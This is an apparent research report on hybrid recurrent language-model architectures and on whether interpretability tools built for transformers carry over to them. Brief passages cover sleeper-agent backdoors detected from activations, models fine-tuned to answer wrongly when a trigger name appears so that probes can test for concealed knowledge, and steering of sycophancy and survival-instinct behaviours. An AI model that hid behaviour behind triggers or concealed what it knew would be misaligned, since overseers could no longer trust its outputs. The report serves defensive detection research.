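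K3.1 Pro's lead is not clear evidence that its architecture is better. Kimi's announcement describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and few developers have trained anything as large. Amazon Ergo, the leading US model, came second among the open-weight models that Raschka discusses, with 323 points. It has no recurrent layers and mixes sliding-window attention with attention over the full text. The ranking does show that a model can reach the top of the open-weight field with recurrent layers in three quarters of its stack.

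In Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept the 69 recurrent layers but switched the 24 attention layers to a sparse method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. For each query, a small learned component picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens, and the layer attends only to those. So when there are more than 2,048 earlier tokens, no layer in the leading open-weight model takes a weighted average over all of them.

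### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had adopted a hybrid design earlier and then dropped it. Its MiniMax-Text-01 alternated Lightning Attention with softmax attention. In late 2025 its successor M2 went back to softmax attention over the full text in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the decision in a post titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

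The main reason was a weakness that didn't show up on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and BBH, where the hybrid had looked as good as full attention. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model combines several facts to reach an answer. The team then built tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun writes that they didn't know whether the tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses they had missed. Efficient attention is supposed to save compute, and finding out would have taken a great deal of it.

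The other reason was software. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but Sun lists three problems that stood in the way in practice:

- *Numerical precision.* Linear attention is much more sensitive to rounding than full attention, so it is harder to store the state in a compact number format. The Olmo team later suspected a similar problem.
- *Prefix caching.* Many requests begin with text that the server has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. With a KV cache, the server can reuse the entries for whatever part matches. With a recurrent layer, it needs a copy of the state from exactly the point where the texts diverge, or from some earlier point.
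- *Speculative decoding.* To save time, a cheap model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. If the large model rejects a token, the server can delete its cache entries, but a recurrent layer has already blended the token into its state.

Sun thought all three were solvable, and Moonshot has since made progress on at least one. Kimi's launch post for K3 (2026) acknowledges that Kimi Delta Attention makes conventional prefix caching harder. Moonshot wrote its own version of prefix caching for vLLM. In coding work, its service now reads more than 90% of input from the cache, and Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input.

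MiniMax also tried a different kind of hybrid, combining full attention with sliding-window attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes many such variants, trained on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. All of them got worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt. Sun's explanation is that the model had already formed its long-range attention heads early in training. Some of these heads retrieve facts from far back in the text, and others continue patterns that appeared earlier. Further training could hardly move these functions elsewhere, and the team could not identify every head that needed to keep full attention.

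This second set of results is weak evidence about Kimi K3 or Olmo Hybrid, because the MiniMax team started with a model already trained with full attention and restricted its attention afterwards, and the restricted layers were not recurrent. The multi-hop problem is more relevant because it arose in a true hybrid, and only at scale. Kimi K3's score on long documents suggests that newer recurrent layers have reduced the problem. Still, nobody has published a version of Kimi K3 with full attention in every layer, and such a model might reason better.

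### Sparse attention

MiniMax did not stay with full attention for long, but it did not return to recurrent layers either. Its M3 model uses a sparse method that Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe. Each layer works in two stages:

1. A small indexer gives every earlier token a score for the current query. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and takes the highest score in each block as the score of that block.
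2. The layer selects 16 blocks, always including the most recent one, and computes ordinary softmax attention over the tokens in them.

The second stage therefore reads at most 16 × 128 = 2,048 tokens, however long the text is. Unlike a sliding window, the indexer can pick a relevant passage from anywhere in the text.

At one million tokens, this method needs 28.4 times less computation per token than full attention. Attention over the selected blocks takes about 1/256 as much computation as full attention at that length, according to the paper's formulas. The indexer accounts for almost nine tenths of the remaining computation because it still has to score every earlier token. Its work grows with the square of the text's length, as in full attention, but each comparison takes much less computation.

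Lai and colleagues trained a 109-billion-parameter model with sparse softmax attention on 3 trillion tokens, and it performed on par with the same model using full attention. On NVIDIA's H800 chip, it processed a million-token prompt 14.2 times faster and generated text 7.6 times faster. They chose sparse softmax attention to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. Developers can also convert a trained transformer to the method with almost no loss. Both advantages favour designs close to the transformer, which is consistent with Hooker's hardware lottery.

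Sparse attention reduces the number of tokens a layer reads, but it normally keeps the whole KV cache because a later query might select any token. Some versions also shrink the cache. According to *MISA* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's indexer selects from keys and values already compressed by a factor of four, though the cache still grows with the length of the text.

Sparse attention has spread quickly. In Raschka's gallery, 14 cards list DeepSeek's method, including those for Mistral, Tencent and GLM models, and eight more list other versions of sparse attention. Four of the 22 models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GigaChat 4, also have recurrent layers. The two approaches are complementary because replacing an attention layer with a recurrent one removes its cache, while making the remaining attention layers sparse cuts the time they spend on long texts.

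### The closed models

None of these counts covers the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies do not publish the models' architectures in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has recurrent layers.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, put the chance that one of the three frontier closed models is a recurrent network at "around a coin flip" in 2026, though he called this a total guess. He seems to mean a hybrid like those discussed here. If the three labs chose independently and with equal odds, an even chance that at least one uses recurrent layers would mean about a 21% chance for each. Their choices are probably linked, however, since all three face the same costs and read the same research.

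Lambert argues on economic grounds that if hybrids keep their advantage in training efficiency at the largest scale, a company that spends heavily on compute has a strong reason to use them. He adds that the closed labs may already have something just as efficient with further benefits. Sparse attention also makes long texts more efficient to process, without using recurrence.

The open-weight models from two of these companies offer a little evidence in the other direction. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 both mix local and full attention, and Raschka lists no recurrent layers for either. But a company may well keep its best design for the models it sells. Kimi K3, which came out after Lambert made his guess, strengthens his argument somewhat by showing that a hybrid can work at close to frontier scale. None of the closed labs appears to have said which design it uses.

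## How narrow is alignment research, and what keeps it on transformers?

Interpretability is the part of alignment research most confined to transformers. Nearly all recent interpretability work on language models has studied them, while most behavioural tests would run on any model that reads and writes text. Nobody seems to have counted the papers by architecture, so "nearly all" is the judgement of people who survey the field. Researchers have stayed with transformers because the most widely used models are transformers, and because earlier results and software were built around them. The software has begun to support recurrent models, but it still gives researchers access to much less of a recurrent layer than of an attention layer.

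### Behaviour and internals

Much alignment research judges a model by what it writes. In an evaluation, researchers set tasks and score the answers. In red-teaming, they try to provoke harmful answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. None of these methods depends on particular layers, since even in preference training, standard software calculates the adjustments for whatever layers the model has.

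Interpretability researchers study a model's internals, so many of their methods refer to specific parts. For example, they can't patch an attention head in a layer that has none. They also need more access to the model. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, by CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, reports that among the studies it assessed, most of those that fine-tuned models or examined their internals needed the weights, whereas prompting also works on closed models. An outside researcher can therefore test how Claude Fable 5.2 behaves without knowing whether it has recurrent layers, but can't examine its internals.

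Models can also behave alike but work differently inside. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared how transformers, state-space models and hybrids learn a task from examples in the prompt. Their performance was broadly similar, but their internal mechanisms differed. An explanation based on one architecture may therefore be wrong for another that performs similarly.

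Behavioural methods don't always give the same results on a new architecture. For instance, a hybrid model trained with much of Olmo 3's post-training recipe was worse at competition maths. But the team could apply the recipe and measure the outcome without inventing new methods.

The narrowness of interpretability research matters because interpretability is partly meant to detect problems that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears. Standard behavioural tests can miss the hidden behaviour, but other researchers detected it from the models' activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says, however, that developers at the time generally trained, tested and monitored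 AI systems without relying on any understanding of their internals. A change of architecture would therefore have disrupted few of the safety measures then in use, and would have done more damage to methods that researchers hoped to use later.

### The field began on other networks

Interpretability research predates transformers. Barez and colleagues trace it back through several kinds of network, including the recurrent networks of the 1990s. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman analysed how the state of a small recurrent network changed as the network read a sentence word by word. Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996) extracted finite automata from such networks.

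A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them at each input. For example, an automaton that tracks whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of 1s needs two states and switches between them at each 1. To extract an automaton from a network, researchers can group similar network states and record which group follows which after each input. If the automaton gives the same answers as the network, it compactly describes what the network computes.

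In 2015 and 2016, two teams inspected individual neurons in larger recurrent networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, although nobody had explicitly trained the networks to do so. In 2020, the "circuits" programme of Chris Olah and colleagues described a convolutional image network as a set of understandable features, such as curves, connected by understandable algorithms.

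By then, many language researchers had already moved to transformers. Attention weights were convenient to inspect, though researchers soon disagreed about how much these weights explain. The 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues extended the circuits approach to transformers. Researchers went on to study particular attention heads, and by mid-2024 they had used sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

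The older work on recurrent networks may become relevant again as recurrent layers return. Extracting an automaton makes sense when a network's state has a fixed size, whereas a transformer's cache grows with each token. However, the networks of the early 1990s were tiny, while a single Gated DeltaNet head of width 128 has a state of 16,384 numbers, so sorting its states into a manageable number of groups would be far harder.

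### How narrow is interpretability now?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says the "vast majority" of work to date had covered three families: convolutional image models, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. Both text families are transformers. Nearly two years later, Barez and colleagues write that researchers developed and tested the methods in their survey "predominantly in transformer-based autoregressive language models", meaning transformers that write text one token at a time. They think most of the field's aims would apply to any architecture. Its methods and best-known results are narrower.

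These are expert judgements. There appears to be no published count of interpretability or alignment papers by architecture to check them against. An online map of the safety field, which includes the page *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, counts papers by research agenda instead. For example, it lists 11 papers on written rules and values for models and four on filtering training data.

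The nearest thing to a count of transformer studies comes from linguistics. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed research on what language models learn about syntax, keeping 337 of 636 candidate papers. They left out studies of other architectures because, they explain, transformers were the dominant models in 2026, so the review can't show what share of the research covers transformers. Its public database records why each of the other 299 papers was left out, which would let someone work out part of the answer.

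The review does show how narrow the research is even within transformers. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. BERT reads a text in both directions to fill in missing words, while a chatbot writes from left to right. Of the studies, 59% looked only at models of BERT's type and 28% only at the left-to-right type, though the balance has shifted towards left-to-right models in recent years. Syntax is a small and unusual part of interpretability, so these percentages don't apply to alignment research. They suggest that researchers return to a few familiar models, which Graichen and colleagues attribute partly to BERT's early availability.

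### Open questions about recurrent states

Barez and colleagues list three questions about recurrent models that research on transformers has not addressed:

- *How does a recurrent state store and update information?* Researchers can't look up a single token's entry in it, as they can in a transformer's cache.
- *Do recurrent states use superposition?* This is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, by means of overlapping directions. The memory collisions in linear attention also come from overlap, but between stored items, which may or may not be the same problem.
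- *How can researchers trace cause and effect across state updates?* Replacing one token's cache entry changes what later tokens can read from it. A change to a recurrent state passes through every later update, which may shrink it, overwrite it or mix it with something else.

Some newer transformers also raise problems. Many now divide their feed-forward layers into experts, as Kimi K3 does. Patching an activation in one layer may change which experts later layers use, making it hard to separate the patch's direct effect from the effect of the different experts. Barez and colleagues add that the number of possible routes makes circuits harder to find. A single layer of Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, which allows about 7 × 10³³ possible selections. So a method that works on a small transformer without experts may need changes for a modern model even if attention is unchanged.

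### Why researchers stay with familiar models

Researchers can study the internals of a model only if they have its weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the models available to them mostly reflect particular research or commercial interests and are not a representative sample of possible models. For years, nearly all the useful models with available weights were transformers.

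That explanation has weakened, since almost a quarter of the models in Raschka's gallery have recurrent layers. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also lists Samba, Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 as recent hybrid projects. Olmo Hybrid is especially useful for research because it has a closely matched transformer, Olmo 3. Olmo Hybrid's weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on one large GPU. Kimi K3's would take up 5.6 terabytes at the same precision, so few academic groups could run it, let alone train sparse autoencoders on it.

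Earlier studies also influence which models researchers choose. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues studied how language models handle a conflict between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the experiments on the same two main models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and added Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the findings held more widely. All three are transformers, and all came from TransformerLens, the interpretability library used in the original study. This was a reasonable choice for a replication, because a failure on a very different model would have been hard to explain. But if most follow-up studies make the same choice, the field will learn whether its results hold across transformers but little about whether they hold for other architectures.

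Shared benchmarks probably matter less here than in other areas of AI, because interpretability lacks widely accepted ones, according to Barez and colleagues. A few standard examples partly take their place, such as the circuit in GPT-2 small for *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and researchers have worked out which attention heads produce that answer. Someone with a new method for finding circuits can check it against this one, which is a good reason to start with GPT-2 small again.

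Reviews of the field have similar limits. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) covers only transformers, as its title indicates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) has a broader title, but its selection criteria prioritize modern transformers. It includes related architectures "when methodologically relevant" and excludes "unrelated neural architectures". A newcomer who relies on such reviews will read about few recurrent models.

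### Software written for transformer layers

TransformerLens lets researchers read and change a model's activations at named points, called hooks. Until recently, its design assumed that the model was a transformer. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that earlier versions had to fit every model into a single transformer implementation inside the library. This let researchers write their code once and use it on every supported model. But each new architecture took a lot of work to add, and the library fell behind the models people wanted to study.

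Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps each model's original code and attaches the hooks through an adapter. It supports 48 architectures, while version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. The new ones include two Mamba architectures and several hybrids. Larson, the library's main maintainer, describes these as "rough, proof-of-concept implementations" and lists fuller support as a goal for the next year. He is also building a tool that uses Claude to draft new adapters, which could make it easier to add unusual designs.

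TransformerLens' documentation for Qwen3.5 describes an adapter for the model, a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. The documentation for Gated DeltaNet lists what a researcher can read while the model processes a prompt. This includes the queries, keys and values, the forgetting and overwriting strengths, and the output of the recurrence, but not the recurrent state itself.

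While the model generates text, the hooks expose only the layer's input and output. This is a serious limit for models that reason at length, because they write most of the text they process. A researcher can read the internal values afterward by feeding the finished text back in as a prompt, but can't use the hooks to change a value such as the forgetting strength during generation.

The library also has a function that estimates how much each earlier token contributes to the layer's output, by analogy with attention weights. In the notation used earlier for Gated DeltaNet, the documented formula for output token i and earlier token j is

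M_ij = (q_i·k_j) β_j (α_(j+1) × … × α_i)

The documentation warns that the result is approximate because the layer rescales its queries and keys. However, the formula also leaves out the overwriting step. Take the text that moves a meeting from Monday to Thursday, with full overwriting, no forgetting and a query that matches the key exactly. The formula gives Monday and Thursday a weight of 1 each, although the layer has erased Monday and returns only Thursday. To get the right weights, the calculation has to include every overwrite after token j:

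β_j k_jᵀ [α_(j+1)(I − β_(j+1) k_(j+1) k_(j+1)ᵀ) × … × α_i(I − β_i k_i k_iᵀ)] q_i

A researcher who used the simpler formula could attribute an answer to text that no longer affected it. The formula would suit a layer that only adds new information and lets old information decay, as Mamba-2's does.

### Narrowing in AI research at large

There is measured evidence that AI research as a whole has narrowed. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed the AI papers in a large preprint archive up to August 2020. They sorted the papers into topics by which words occur together in the abstracts, then measured topic diversity in three ways.

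One of the measures, called Rao-Stirling, takes each pair of topics, multiplies their shares of the research by the distance between them, and adds up the results. For two topics at a distance of 1, diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they have equal shares and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if one has 90%. By this measure, and by a simpler one based only on shares, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. The third measure, which doesn't depend on the topics' shares, mostly levelled off earlier.

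The transformer also appeared in 2017, but the study gives no reason to connect the two. Klinger and colleagues tracked topics such as recommendation systems and medical imaging rather than architectures. They mainly found a plateau, and only some of their checks showed a decline. Their data end more than two years before ChatGPT, so they can't show how the boom in language models affected the range of research.

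They also found that research involving companies was less diverse than other research in samples of 1,000 papers each. The gap was less clear when they compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each had published. Google, Microsoft and leading universities such as MIT and Stanford were among the narrowest, though the estimates for individual organisations are very uncertain. If the same is true of interpretability, moving research from companies to elite universities would not necessarily broaden it.

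The economic research that Klinger and colleagues review offers a more useful explanation. Researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even when everyone would benefit from maintaining an alternative, because whoever maintains it receives only a small part of the benefit. Tools for recurrent models are a good example. A group that built them in 2023 would have done all the work for a small audience, while the main benefit would have gone to the whole field if hybrids later spread.

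### The case for studying one architecture

Researchers had good reasons to concentrate on transformers. They were the language models people used, so anyone who wanted to make deployed systems safer had to understand them. Concentration also made it easier to build tools, because researchers could share code, compare results on the same models and improve each other's methods. The work still takes a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues note that training *cross-layer transcoders*, which are related to sparse autoencoders and help trace computation through several layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. If the field had divided its effort among several architectures in 2021, it might now have weak tools for all of them. Some of the tools built for transformers have also worked on recurrent models, with varying success.

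This defence is strong for the years when nearly every important language model was a transformer. It is weaker now that the leading open-weight model is a hybrid, because studying the models in use also means studying recurrent layers.

It also leaves out how often researchers studied small stand-ins for deployed models. GPT-2 small, for example, dates from 2019 and has about 124 million parameters. One reason to hope that findings from it would apply to far larger models was their shared architecture. For Kimi K3, that reason still holds to some extent for the attention layers, but not for the recurrent layers, which are about three quarters of the total.

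Work on other architectures could also help researchers understand transformers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that research confined to transformers cannot separate facts about transformers from facts about neural networks in general. It connects this to the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits. If a recurrent model trained on the same data develops the same features as a transformer, those features probably come from the data or the task. If it doesn't, part of what researchers know about language models depends on attention.

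## Do interpretability tools built for transformers work on purely recurrent models?

Mostly they do, at least on small models. Tools that read or change the residual stream worked on Mamba and on RWKV, a recurrent design related to linear attention, with little or no adaptation. Tools aimed at a particular part of a transformer, such as an attention head, had to be aimed at a different part of the recurrent model. Most of the experiments date from 2024, and none used a recurrent model with more than about 7 billion parameters.

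### Steering the residual stream and the state

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) compared recurrent models with transformers of similar size. The steering experiments paired Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same dataset, and RWKV-v5 7B with Llama 2 7B.

They built their steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as sycophancy, hallucination and survival instinct. For each question, they recorded the activations at the answer letter for the answer that showed the behaviour and for the other answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the two. They multiplied it by a number between −3 and 3 and added the result to the residual stream.

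Steering changed answer probabilities by at most about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. The comparison is rough because these maxima come from different behaviours, but Mamba did respond somewhat less than BTLM on a good share of the behaviours. Sycophancy barely changed in either model. RWKV also responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, though its responses were more consistent. For every model, the researchers reported results from the layer with the largest effect, so steering at a layer chosen in advance would probably have less effect.

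Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because such models compress the whole text into a state. That didn't happen, but the state gave them a second place to intervene. They computed a vector from the states in the same way and added it to the state. In the notation used earlier for Mamba-2, adding a vector δ to the state h_t makes the next state

A_(t+1)(h_t + δ) + B_(t+1) x_(t+1) = h_(t+1) + A_(t+1) δ

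if the input stays the same. The added vector stays in the state and fades only as fast as the layer forgets, so a single addition can affect many later tokens. Ordinary steering adds its vector again at every token the model generates.

In one example, the researchers took the difference between the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to RWKV's state once, just before the reply. The model then wrote its story about dogs in French. The French text must have helped, since a model tends to continue in the language it started in. In the multiple-choice tests, steering the state worked on both recurrent models. Combining it with ordinary steering usually added only a little, probably because a change to the residual stream already flows into the state.

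### Intermediate predictions and concealed answers

The *logit lens* applies a model's final step to the residual stream partway through the model, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The *tuned lens* first adjusts the stream with a small linear map trained for that layer. Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

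Mamba's early layers looked different because the lens mostly returned the token the model had just read. The researchers attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. Some transformers do this too, so the difference has little to do with recurrence.

The probe experiment is the most relevant to alignment. The team fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM separately on each of eleven question sets. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. The team then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A probe that still found the right answer would be detecting information that the model represented internally but did not output.

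Success is measured as the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true answer above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The six kinds of probe averaged between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on BTLM. (The paper's main table lists 0.52 for one of the BTLM probes, but that probe's results on the eleven tasks average 0.71.) Scores varied widely by task, with most probes on Mamba scoring about 0.98 for judging sentiment and close to 0.5 on two of the arithmetic tasks.

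The team also built an anomaly detector that learned what the probe readings look like on easy Alice questions and flagged anything unusual. It was slightly worse at separating Bob's questions from Alice's on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85). Both tests use a crude kind of dishonesty that depends on a single name, so they are stronger evidence that the tools transfer to Mamba than that the tools would catch a deceptive model.

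### Finding and editing facts

Mamba has no separate attention and feed-forward layers. Each block starts with a short *convolution*, which blends a token with the few before it. A state-space layer comes next, and then a *gate* multiplies its output by numbers computed from the current token. A final matrix writes the result to the residual stream.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for the places where Mamba 2.8B recalls facts, using Pythia 2.8B as the transformer for comparison. They ran the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", then the same prompt with Pelé's name. Next they copied activations from the Jordan run into the Pelé run, one layer and token at a time, and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back:

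(p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

Across 400 facts, the two places that stood out were the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the person's name and the late layers at the last token of the prompt. Earlier studies had found the same two places in GPT models. However, a transformer's feed-forward layers matter at the first place but not the second, while no part of the Mamba block specialised in this way.

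That complicates ROME, a method for changing a single fact by editing one weight matrix. ROME treats the matrix W as a memory that returns a value for each key. For a key k of length one and a new value v, the simplest such edit is

W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

The new matrix returns v for k and gives the same output as before for anything perpendicular to k. This is the same arithmetic as a full overwrite in Gated DeltaNet, applied to permanent weights instead of the state. (ROME itself also tries to limit side effects on other facts.)

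ROME edits a feed-forward matrix in a transformer. Sharma and colleagues instead tried editing three matrices in each Mamba block, using 2,000 invented facts. A good edit had to change the answer, still work when the prompt was reworded, and leave similar facts unchanged. Edits to all three matrices met these criteria across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix worked best. Edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly in some middle layers, although the patching results could have suggested editing there.

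*Attention knock-out* transferred only partly to Mamba. In a transformer, a researcher can stop one token from reading one earlier token and leave everything else intact. Mamba's convolution and state blend the tokens together, so Sharma and colleagues could only cut a token off from all later tokens at once. The results looked similar to those for GPT models, but the cruder method could not isolate the role of the prompt's last token.

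### How a small Mamba model picks a name

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, went further and tried to trace a whole computation. They used a version of the name task, since researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 small does it. One prompt begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office". In the next sentence, Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the prompt stops before the recipient's name, which should be "Lucas". They chose Mamba-370M because it was the smallest Mamba model that did the task well, with about 96% accuracy.

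The researchers mainly had to adapt the tools to how Mamba moves information between tokens. A transformer does this only through attention, while Mamba uses both its convolution and its state. To block both, the researchers replaced the input to the convolution, which also feeds the state. To tell them apart, they replaced the convolution's contribution from each nearby token separately. They also changed an automatic method for estimating how much each connection between layers matters, so that it gave a separate estimate for every token position.

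Layer 39 of 48 was a bottleneck. The researchers blocked every layer from moving the relevant information between tokens, then restored layers one by one until accuracy reached about 90%. They always needed to restore layers 39 and 15. Layer 39's convolution moves each name one token forward, so information about "Isaac" enters the state at the comma after it.

To change the model's answer, the researchers also averaged, for each name, the vector that enters layer 39's state one token after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well in the second sentence, where names appear again. Some earlier layer must therefore mark the repeats, but the researchers did not work out how. The circuit is only partly explained, but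 the central claim about layer 39 has good support because the intervention produced the predicted answers.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) later found the same one-token shift in Mamba-130M on a different task, *induction*, in which a model that has seen A followed by B should predict B when A appears again. Transformers typically do this with two attention heads. One attaches information about A to the token B, and the other uses it to find B when A reappears. In Mamba, the convolution in layer 17 blends A and B, and the result enters the state at the token after B. Replacing the state's input at that token lowered the score for B by 9 to 17 points, while replacing it at B had no effect. A researcher who checked only B's position would have concluded that this layer played no part. Neither team knows why Mamba uses the shift.

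### Hidden attention

Many transformer tools start from attention weights, which Mamba doesn't compute. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) showed how to recover an equivalent. Because the state update is linear, each output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, and the weights form the same kind of matrix that Dao and Gu used to express Mamba-2 as a matrix multiplication. Unlike softmax weights, these can be negative and need not sum to one.

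A transformer has one of these matrices per attention head. The first Mamba has far more, with one for every channel (every coordinate of the vector that the layer processes), and each of those is a sum of N matrices, where N is the size of the channel's state. Ali and colleagues compare a small image model based on Mamba, with 384 channels, to a transformer with 3 heads. The Mamba model has 128 times as many matrices per layer, or about 2,000 times as many if the matrices in each sum are counted separately, with the usual N of 16. That is too many to inspect, so Ali and colleagues average over the channels.

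The main tests used image classifiers. With *attention rollout*, which multiplies the matrices of successive layers together, the maps separated objects from their backgrounds with 71.0% of pixels correct for Mamba and 66.8% for the transformer. With a more elaborate method, the transformer did better, with 79.3% correct against 74.7% for Mamba. Mamba's maps are therefore about as useful as a transformer's, at least for images.

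For language, hidden attention is incomplete because it covers only the state, not the convolution before it. If the convolution has moved information about "Isaac" to the comma's position, the method attributes that information to the comma.

### LaTIM and MambaLRP

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) closed that gap by following each token's contribution through the convolution, the state, the gate and the output matrix. This gives one score per pair of tokens in each layer instead of thousands of matrices. The contributions don't add up exactly because the convolution is followed by a nonlinear function, SiLU, which turns an input of 2 into 1.76 but two separate inputs of 1 into 0.73 each, or 1.46 in total. Pitorro and Treviso accepted this error, but they also retrained a Mamba-2 model without SiLU, which removed the error and left translation quality almost unchanged.

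LaTIM was tested on models with 13 million parameters that had learned to copy a string of 50 tokens, a task in which the correct source of each token is known. On Mamba-2, LaTIM's best variant scored 0.86 for average precision (1 is perfect), compared with 0.49 for hidden attention. The difference was smaller on the original Mamba, where LaTIM scored 0.47 and hidden attention 0.36.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) had instead adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output score and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. In Mamba, the total changed at SiLU, the state-space layer and the gate. For example, if the gate multiplies 3x by 2x, the output at x = 1 is 6, but the basic method multiplies the input, 1, by the slope, 12, and gets twice the output. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a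 constant, which restores the total to 6. It also holds some quantities constant in SiLU and the state-space layer.

To test the explanations, the researchers removed words from film reviews, starting with those rated most important, and compared the effect with removing the least important words first. On Mamba 2.8B, MambaLRP scored 1.16 and the better of two hidden-attention methods scored 0.45 (higher is better). The fix for the state-space layer mattered most, and without it the score in a separate test fell from 1.98 to 0.58.

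Each team's method performed best in that team's own tests. In Pitorro and Treviso's copying test, MambaLRP had an average precision of 0.22, lower than hidden attention's. MambaLRP traces the final output back to the input words, while LaTIM's best variants show which tokens contribute to which others within a layer. A researcher would probably want MambaLRP to explain a classification and LaTIM to study how a layer retrieves information.

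Pitorro and Treviso used LaTIM in this second way to examine recall, the known weakness of recurrent models. Mamba-2 did well when a long text contained one key and its number, but much worse with several keys. In one failure by a 370-million-parameter model, the scores showed that it had not focused on the right key. In a task that required counting words, the weight on repeated words faded over time, which may explain the miscounts. This fits the earlier finding that Mamba-2 loses a fact in a long stretch of filler. The study didn't include a transformer of the same size for comparison.

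### Do the two families learn the same features?

Sparse autoencoders need only a set of activations, so they run on Mamba unchanged. Wang and colleagues trained them on every layer of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, two models with the same training text and tokens. For each Pythia feature, they searched for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens.

| What they compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
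| --- | --- |
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of a second Pythia with a different random start | 0.76 |
| Features from a second autoencoder on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

The last two rows make this result convincing because changing the architecture lowered the match by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. The true gap may be somewhat larger, since Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidate features. A repeat with RWKV-169M gave similar but slightly lower figures.

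The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually matched at 0.3 to 0.8. The features most relevant to alignment, such as one for deception, would presumably be complex, so the evidence that they match is weaker.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of the features in Mamba-130M align with a feature in Pythia-70M, but this adds little to the earlier evidence. The researchers count two features as aligned if more than 35% of the tokens that activate either one activate both. The best pair reached only 41%, and they chose the threshold after seeing the range of scores. They also had no random baseline, and two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would overlap by 33%.

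### What had to change, and how small the models were

| Tool | Change needed for a recurrent model | Largest recurrent model tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering vectors | None; the state is an extra target | 7 billion parameters |
| Tuned lens | None | 3 billion |
| Probes | None | 2.8 billion |
| Sparse autoencoders | None | 169 million |
| Activation patching | None on the residual stream; new targets inside a block | 2.8 billion |
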